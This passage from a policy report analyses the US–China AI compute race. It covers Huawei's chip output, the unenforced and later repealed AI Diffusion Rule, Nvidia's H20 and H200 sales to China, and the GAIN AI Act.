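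Software is a further obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Other companies may have done better since. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is right, Chinese hardware can already train large models, and the chip shortage is a bigger obstacle than software.

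Anthropic answers the charge that export controls push China toward self-reliance by pointing out that Beijing's big chip programmes, such as Made in China 2025, began before the controls. That is true, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Huawei now has customers who would have bought from Nvidia, and their complaints help it improve its software. The stronger reply is that if transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Anthropic expects, Chinese self-sufficiency in the 2030s will come too late to matter much. Epoch AI estimates that even if China's HBM production grew eighteenfold from 2026 to 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. But the controls may have helped to create a strong competitor if transformative AI takes decades.

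### Electricity without enough chips

China can add power plants and grid connections more easily than the United States, which the Carnegie Endowment says faces slow permits, political opposition and tightening limits on grid capacity. Inefficient chips are less of a problem for a country with plenty of electricity. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 needs about 1.4.

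To match Colossus 2 at that rate, Huawei would need about 3.1 gigawatts and 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs. China could supply the electricity, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 of these chips by March 2026, and 1.9 million exceeds its entire output of AI chips this year, so cheap power can't currently close the gap. American data centres still used more electricity than Chinese ones in 2024, at 184–231 terawatt-hours against about 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

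The LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then China may have its own extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest chip features, and American data center builders may be short of electricity. US companies can avoid some of the shortage by building in the Gulf or elsewhere abroad. The United States would then still lead in the compute its companies own, but another government would control the land and electricity supply.

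### What the lead could buy

Amodei's main argument is about safety. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead over China, American developers might be able to spend six months making sure their systems were safe. He has since become more worried about the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he calls on developers to improve their models more slowly. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On these terms, American developers can slow down only if China is far enough behind or slows down too. The lead is now six to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it.

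Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees that time is valuable but doesn't think a lead can provide enough of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he writes that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China. He would go back to building AI only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible, while also trying to slow China.

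The case for urgency depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a few months' lead could grow into a decisive one. Anthropic expects whoever has the most compute to benefit most from this process. According to Rhodium Group, Huang sees it as a normal step in AI development and therefore considers a temporary lead less important than keeping China dependent on American chips. Much of the disagreement about export controls stems from these different forecasts, and data on chips can't show which is right.

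The military argument has a similar gap. Anthropic points to Chinese forces that use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and warns that new capabilities can enter military use within weeks. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates. A slightly better model wouldn't obviously let the US defeat a country with more factories, engineers and minerals, and China might react dangerously to an overwhelming American advantage.

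Cybersecurity is the clearest example of how much a lead of a few months can matter. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Defenders with early access had about five months to make such repairs before Zhipu's model reached a similar level. That head start is useful, but it applies to one set of weaknesses and is far from lasting military dominance.

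Economic benefits depend less on who has the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete on things other than scale, partly because they have to. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in *Fortune*, complains more broadly that controls don't fix America's competitiveness problems. Anthropic accepts that China could gain more from slightly worse models if its factories and offices adopted them faster. But widespread use also takes a lot of compute, because every answer a model gives runs on chips. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

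### Chinese models in American data centres

Chinese developers can reach foreign users without exporting chips. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips, often in rented data centres. The more of this capacity American companies build around the world, the easier it is for Chinese models to spread.

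Some American businesses use Chinese AI models. The House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Epoch AI also lists Cursor as a user of Colossus 2.

Hosting Chinese models on American servers does little to weaken the US compute lead. A host that runs DeepSeek's model in Virginia gives DeepSeek no chips to train the next one, and an American company keeps the rent. DeepSeek does gain reputation and users, and some Chinese developers now ask large commercial users to pay for a licence. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the world to rely on American models, and more compute won't solve it. Controls on what Chinese companies may rent don't help either, because the company renting the chips is often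 American. A ban on hosting these models in the United States would have little effect abroad, where other companies could run the same files on the same Nvidia chips. The committees' proposal to develop better American open-weight models at least addresses the reason customers choose Chinese ones.

### What GPU clouds add, and what a bankruptcy would take away

If GPU clouds add 5 gigawatts in 2026, as Nvidia expected, they will gain about 6 million H100-equivalents, assuming 500 chips per megawatt and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. That is roughly a quarter of Nvidia's output for the year and seven times Huawei's. GPU clouds' share of new US capacity may be lower than a quarter, because companies such as Nebius and Nscale also build in Europe and hyperscalers install their own chips alongside Nvidia's.

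Not all of this adds to the American lead. Nvidia sells every advanced chip it can make, so if CoreWeave bought fewer, Microsoft or Meta would probably buy more. GPU clouds mainly contribute places to put the chips. They can avoid waiting years for a new grid connection by taking over former bitcoin mines and other sites that already have power. At Horinger, the first building opened about 20 months after land clearing began. An American company starting with an empty field and no grid connection might wait far longer.

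The US compute lead could survive the bankruptcy of several GPU clouds, because the chips would still work and somebody would still own them. Lenders with a claim on the chips, such as CoreWeave's, would have good reason to keep the clusters running or sell them quickly to someone who would, since an idle chip earns nothing and loses value every month. Customers such as Meta would also want the service to continue. Service could still be disrupted for weeks or months while courts and creditors settled who paid for electricity and repairs. Some chips might also be sold abroad, where the United States has less control over who uses them.

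The larger loss would come from chips that nobody ordered. Suppose GPU clouds bought no chips for a year, no one took their place, and compute in both countries otherwise grew by a factor of 3.3. If GPU clouds account for a quarter of new American capacity, a sevenfold US lead would shrink to about 5.8-fold. By the earlier formula, the lead would shorten by about two months.

A general collapse in AI investment would do more damage. If all American construction stopped for a year while China's compute kept growing at the world's recent rate, the US lead would fall from seven times China's compute to about twice. But China could hardly grow that fast with its own chips. Huawei's output for 2026 would add only about 44% to the 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, and growth at that rate would leave the United States with almost five times as much compute as China. The rest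 of the growth would have to come from American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

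## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licensing plan that was never enforced

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published a plan to control where companies could build large clusters of American AI chips. The 2022 and 2023 controls had dealt mainly with China and with Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country but exempted the buyers the bureau trusted most. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

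### Three groups of countries

The rule treated 18 countries as close allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany. A company based in one of them, or in the United States, could receive chips anywhere in the group without a licence after signing a certificate about how it would use the chips. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which include China.

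Every other country fell into a middle group, about 120 of them according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates were in it, but so were Switzerland, Poland and most of the European Union's other members. BIS gave each of these countries a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, that comes to

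790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900

chips, or about 50,000, the figure that Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also gives. The ceiling was the same for every country, so India could buy no more than Iceland. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached the ceiling, and would then refuse further applications. A government could get its ceiling doubled by promising the United States that it would protect the chips.

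Small orders needed no licence. A company outside Country Group D:5 and without a Chinese parent could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, directly from an exporter. These orders didn't count towards the national ceilings, which BIS applied only to licensed chips.

### Approved operators

A data centre operator could avoid the national ceiling by getting BIS to approve it in advance. The rule offered two kinds of approval.

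Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for universal approval, which let them build in any country outside Group D:5 and Macau. They had to keep at least 75% of the AI compute they owned in the United States and the close allies, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

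Companies from the middle group could also apply for national approval, but each approval covered only one country. The limit applied to each company separately and rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the limits so that clusters built under this approval would be about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
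| National ceiling, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National ceiling after government promises | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Company with national approval, end of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| Company with national approval, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| Company with national approval, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Newer chips have a higher TPP than the H100, so a buyer would have reached each limit with fewer of them.

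Both kinds of approval came with strict security conditions. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified data. They couldn't have windows in their server rooms, and they needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. They had to vet their staff, stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and network equipment, and disclose all but the smallest Chinese shareholdings. Twice a year they had to report how many chips they had and where.

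The owner of the chips had to apply for approval, and any other company operating them needed its own. This would have complicated arrangements such as Nebius's partner model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sent to approved operators didn't count against the host country's ceiling.

### The same cluster in Malaysia

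Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and in late 2025 an American GPU cloud and an Emirati one each wanted to install 70,000 H100s in Malaysia. Under the earlier controls, neither would have needed a licence, because those controls didn't cover ordinary sales to Malaysia.

Neither company could have built the cluster with ordinary licences, because it amounts to 1.1 billion TPP and Malaysia's ceiling for all buyers together was 790 million. Even if Malaysia had obtained double that ceiling, this one cluster would have used 70% of it. Ordinary licences would also usually have lasted only a year.

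The American company could have applied for universal approval, but the 7% limit would have required it to own a million H100s in total to put 70,000 in Malaysia. At $2 an hour, CoreWeave's entire 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion would have rented about 110,000 H100s for the year, so even the largest GPU cloud probably owned far fewer than a million. A hyperscaler could have met the condition easily. If Google owned 15% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies had sold by the end of 2025, it could have placed 210,000 in Malaysia.

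| Route | Hyperscaler with 3 million H100s | American GPU cloud with 300,000 | Emirati GPU cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal approval | Up to 210,000 in Malaysia | Up to 21,000 | Not eligible |
| National approval for Malaysia | Not needed | Up to 100,000 at the end of 2025 | Same limit, if its government had an arrangement with Washington |
| Ordinary licences | Not needed | A share of Malaysia's 50,000 | A share of Malaysia's 50,000 |

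Both GPU clouds would therefore have needed national approval. The Emirati company's application would also have depended on an arrangement between the US and Emirati governments, and BIS could have asked Malaysia for promises before approving either company. If the Emirati company later wanted a site in Indonesia, it would have had to apply again. A company with universal approval would only have had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data centre.

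The rule favoured large American companies partly because its limits were percentages of what a company already owned, and American hyperscalers owned the most. They could also spread the cost of the security rules over more data centres, and they already sold the US government services that met the FedRAMP High security standard. A smaller American GPU cloud had a clear advantage over an Emirati rival in Europe or Japan, where the American company needed no licence, but a much smaller advantage in Malaysia.

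### Limits on renting and on finished models

The rule also restricted some remote access. In the earlier example, a Chinese company rented H100s from a Japanese owner in Osaka. To receive new chips without a licence, that owner would have had to promise not to let any company based outside the United States and the close allies rent them to train an advanced model. Approved operators had to accept a similar condition.

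BIS made the weights of advanced models, the numbers that a model learns in training, a controlled item. It defined an advanced model as one that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had unpublished weights, and was more capable than the best published model. The control applied even if foreign engineers had trained the model abroad on American chips, including older ones. The Chinese company would have needed a licence to download its model from Osaka, and BIS would have presumed denial.

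The threshold of 10^26 operations was high. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its full speed on 16-bit numbers would take about 290 days to reach it. A Chinese developer could have trained smaller models in Osaka, or rented chips there to serve its customers. It might also have avoided the control on weights by publishing them, as many Chinese developers do. The rule would have closed the loophole for rented chips only for the largest training runs. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* says that the rule tried to close this loophole and that dropping the rule appeared to reopen it.

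### The case for the rule

BIS argued that the most powerful models could help people build chemical or biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Training these models takes large clusters, so BIS wanted those clusters in countries where theft and resale were least likely. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who issued the rule, presented it as a way to keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

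BIS also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Under a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would have seen who was buying large numbers of chips and where they went. Anthropic supported the rule for these reasons. In the spring of 2025 it asked the government to lower the limit for small orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase among many companies.

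That concern was reasonable, but smuggling chips through the exemption would have been slow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Obtaining that many through the exemption would have taken almost 400 front companies, each buying the maximum for a year. The rule also required buyers to certify their purchases and exporters to report shipments of more than about 200 H100s. Smugglers could have lied, but BIS would have had more records to check than under the earlier controls.

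The rule would also have kept most compute in the United States and allied countries without stopping American companies from building elsewhere. The ceilings for the middle group, at 50,000 H100s for each of about 120 countries, add up to 6 million, before counting approved operators. But demand is concentrated in a few countries. Malaysia and the Emirates wanted far more than 50,000, while most of the group would never have wanted that many.

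### The case against it

European officials objected to the division of their single market. In January 2025, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. The company would probably have lost few sales during the chip shortage, because American buyers would have taken the chips that couldn't go to Malaysia. GPU cloud companies had more to lose, because they can't easily serve customers who insist on keeping data in a country where the companies aren't allowed to build data centers.

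Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would doubt they could get enough American chips and would turn to China. Microsoft was among the companies the rule favoured over smaller rivals, which makes its objection harder to dismiss as self-interest, though the rule would also have limited its own building abroad. But China had few chips to offer, since Huawei couldn't meet demand even at home. Smith's argument is stronger in the long term, because a government that expects American limits has a reason to plan for another supplier.

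Another weakness was that the limits were fixed numbers, and BIS planned to set new ones only for the years after 2027. At the end of 2026, a company with national approval could have had the equivalent of 270,000 H100s in any one country. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had more than five times as much by then. BIS had apparently underestimated how fast the largest sites would grow, so approved foreign operators would have fallen further behind than it intended.

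### Eighteen months without a replacement

In a press release of May 13, 2025, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the administration saw harm to diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

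Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS promised a replacement but gave no date or outline. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's chips, of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and of diversion. Rescinding the rule also allowed for deals with individual governments. Two days later, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it could power about 3.6 million of them, more than 70 times the rule's national ceiling. Chips belonging to approved American operators, however, wouldn't have counted towards that ceiling.

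According to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the controls that predated the Diffusion Rule stayed in force. BIS hadn't removed the rule from its regulations. A copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules, still contained the conditions for approved operators on August 26, 2026.

The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the 2023 provision on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to leave out the most powerful chips, because the rule's own worldwide licence requirement already covered them. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was not obvious which provision still barred an exporter from selling H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

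BIS answered in June 2026 that such sales still needed a licence. Its guidance didn't require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had, as long as they followed the export regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to find out who ultimately owned each customer, wherever it operated.

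### The repeal and what survived it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced a new licence requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The repeal ended the worldwide licence requirement and, with it, the national ceilings. It also removed the control on model weights and several exemptions.

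Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two important parts of the rule that survived. One is an exemption that lets private companies that develop, make or store advanced chips before delivery move them through the supply chain without a licence for each step, as long as neither the company nor the final customer is Chinese.

The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025, this rule generally covered foreign-made chips only if they were going to certain countries or to companies with a Chinese parent. The Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a data centre in Osaka is therefore still subject to US export law, even though sending it there no longer requires a licence under the Diffusion Rule. Without that authority, BIS would find it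 harder to control what the chip's owner later does with it, including who is allowed to use it.

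## The H20 and H200: selling chips to China

The Diffusion Rule kept the presumption of denial for China, but Nvidia could still sell chips there that fell below BIS's thresholds. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration also agreed to license sales of two chips that needed permission, the H20 and then the much faster H200. Chinese companies received few of either chip under those licences, mainly because their own government held back imports. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping both.

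### A chip designed to fit under the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule caught the H800. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 = 2,368

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, but BIS also restricted weaker data centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 or a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell just below both limits, with a density of about 2.9.

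BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. It took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

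The government reversed course in July and said it would grant licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the proceeds. Kress told analysts later that month that the government hadn't published a regulation requiring this, as Fortune (2025) reported. She estimated that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

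Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip had such flaws. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

### Why memory matters for running models

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter is an 8-bit number, so the most tokens a chip can write per second for a single user is

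memory bandwidth / 70 GB

When running a 70-billion-parameter model for one user, the H20 can generate up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48. The H20 is faster because it reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100, although the H100 calculates almost seven times as fast. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per parameter, so the H20 could calculate 2,100 tokens a second if memory didn't limit it. With one user, its processors are idle nearly all the time while data arrives from memory.

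Operators therefore serve many users at once, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. With 8-bit parameters, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when the number of users exceeds

operations per second / (2 × bytes read per second)

That is 37 users for the H20 and 206 for the H200. The real numbers differ because the chip also has to read a separate record of each conversation. These records also take up memory, and after loading the model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left for them and an H200 has 71.

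Training and reading long prompts depend more on arithmetic, so the H20 is much worse at both. The table gives the manufacturers' figures, rounded.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, trillions | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 5,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
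| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Huawei's 910C calculates faster than its newer 950DT, but the 950DT has better memory, so the better choice depends on the job. Compared with the 950DT, the H20 has the same memory bandwidth but less than a third of the arithmetic speed. The H200 beats both Huawei chips on arithmetic speed and bandwidth, though the 950DT has slightly more memory. Allowing H200 sales was therefore a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales.

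### The conditions for the H200

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell. On December 8 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. For exports to China and Macau, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, and Blackwell chips such as the B300 exceed both limits.

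An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from making them;
- total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, stay within half of what American customers have received for use at home since its launch;
- no military or intelligence user will get the chips or remote access to them;
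- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

The exporter must also list any remote users from China or seven other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither the buyer nor its customers may pass models trained on those chips to undisclosed users without permission.

The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The proclamation of a 25% tariff came on January 14, the day after BIS released the rule (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an importer would presumably pay the tariff when the chips arrived for testing. The government probably collects the money this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

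The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumed it would deny a licence if a Chinese company wanted H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia. In this respect, the rule was stricter for a Chinese-owned data centre in Southeast Asia than for one in Shanghai.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. That month *The Information* reported that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all. The officials wanted the companies to run finished models on Chinese chips.

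The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong doesn't have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to the Reuters report, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia's accounts suggest it sold far fewer. For the quarter to October 25, the company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. At an assumed price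 of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded revenue for the others, dealers may have brought some of them in, or the Reuters figure could be wrong.

Kress ended the shipments on November 17, while she was standing in as chief executive between Huang's resignation that month and his return on November 23. She gave no reason and didn't tell analysts whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

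The halt applies to licensed Hopper chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices. If each card had a TPP just under 4,800, 3 million cards would match the arithmetic speed of about 900,000 H100s. The real figure is probably lower, and the cards may not all be delivered. Still, the orders could bring far more computing power into China than the H200 has so far.

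In early December the policy on the H200 was unsettled. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, withdrawing the licences is still a future step. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

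### Keeping China dependent on Nvidia

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that sales fund American research, and that Chinese developers who write for Nvidia's chips keep improving software that ties them to an American company. If they can't buy from Nvidia, he argues, their orders will pay for Huawei's next chip. Shortly before the Senate hearing, he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, made a similar argument in January, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem",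 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The revenue argument is weak at the moment. Huang has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, roughly 11% of Nvidia's sales at their current rate. But Nvidia can already sell more than it can make, so much of this money would replace sales elsewhere. The $2.4 billion it did receive was 2% of its data centre revenue for the quarter. Nvidia also earns $65 billion in three months, so it isn't short of money for research.

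Prices are better evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with smuggled Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers wouldn't pay this much if they could get enough Huawei chips that did the same job.

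But the strategy also needs Beijing's cooperation. In January, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a complaint by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200. Beijing later limited the dependence Huang hopes for by allowing some imports for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserving the work of running models for domestic suppliers. That lets China use American chips to fill a gap without giving up the market that supports Huawei.

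It is hard to tell from Huawei's sales how much it gains from Nvidia's absence. A memory shortage already keeps Huawei from meeting Chinese demand, so it would probably have sold every chip it made even if Beijing had let in all the H200s. Huang's argument becomes more relevant once Huawei has enough memory and has to look for customers. By then the H200 will be old, and the United States would have to offer a newer chip to compete.

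### How much computing power the sales add

Anthropic's Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or the machines to make them. The main argument on his side is that an H200 is useful as soon as it is installed, while the benefits of Chinese dependence on American chips would take years to appear. Imports also add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it, as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes.

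An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The table compares several quantities of H200s with the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 and the 880,000 that Huawei will produce in 2026. The last column shows how much each quantity would shorten the US compute lead, using the yearly growth of 3.3 times from the earlier discussion.

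| H200s | Addition to China's compute | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Cut in the US lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000, the estimate from Nvidia's revenue | 4% | 9% | under two weeks |
| 200,000, Beijing's reported ceiling | 10% | 23% | 1 month |
| 600,000, the stock in Hong Kong | 30% | 68% | 2.6 months |
| 1 million, ten US licences of 100,000 | 50% | 114% | 4 months |

China's compute has grown since 2025, so these percentages are somewhat too high. But they don't account for the H200's fast memory, which makes it more useful for running models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

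So far the sales have added little to China's total computing power, mostly because of Beijing's decisions. Washington was prepared to license more computing power than Huawei will make all year, and the chips in Hong Kong could cross the border as soon as Beijing changed its mind. The sales could also matter more to a leading lab than to the national total, since 10,000 H200s in one place are enough to train a good model.

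### What an exported chip costs other buyers

An H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as a B300, but about half as much. The memory in 600,000 H200s would therefore be enough for about 300,000 B300s, which together would have about 25% more arithmetic speed than the H200s. At two kilowatts per chip, the B300s would need 600 megawatts of data centre capacity, about a third of what CoreWeave was running in September 2026.

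GPU clouds wouldn't necessarily have received those chips. Hyperscalers and AI labs compete for them too, and packaging or the processors themselves could have run short first. Powered sites are scarcer than chips, so a GPU cloud may also have nowhere to plug them in. Sales to China are more likely to hurt a company like CoreWeave when it has a site ready and Nvidia is late delivering chips.

Chinese companies that can't buy chips may rent them abroad, so Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt both give GPU clouds elsewhere in Asia more potential customers.

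### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, proposed by a group of senators in 2025, would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting controlled chips and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Its main sponsor was Jim Banks, a Republican. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) also lists Roger Wicker, another Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat, among its backers.

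An early draft of the bill gave American buyers priority over customers in allied countries as well, which would have been a problem for GPU clouds building in Europe. The version the White House opposed in November 2025 covered chips controlled for export to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

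Supporters pointed to the chip shortage. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* quotes Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States couldn't use. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, which would have protected their access to chips. AI labs published no formal statements on it. Chris MacKenzie, Carson's colleague, suggested in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that the labs feared Nvidia would move them "to the back of the line". If so, GPU clouds had even more reason to keep quiet, since most of them buy nearly all their chips from Nvidia.

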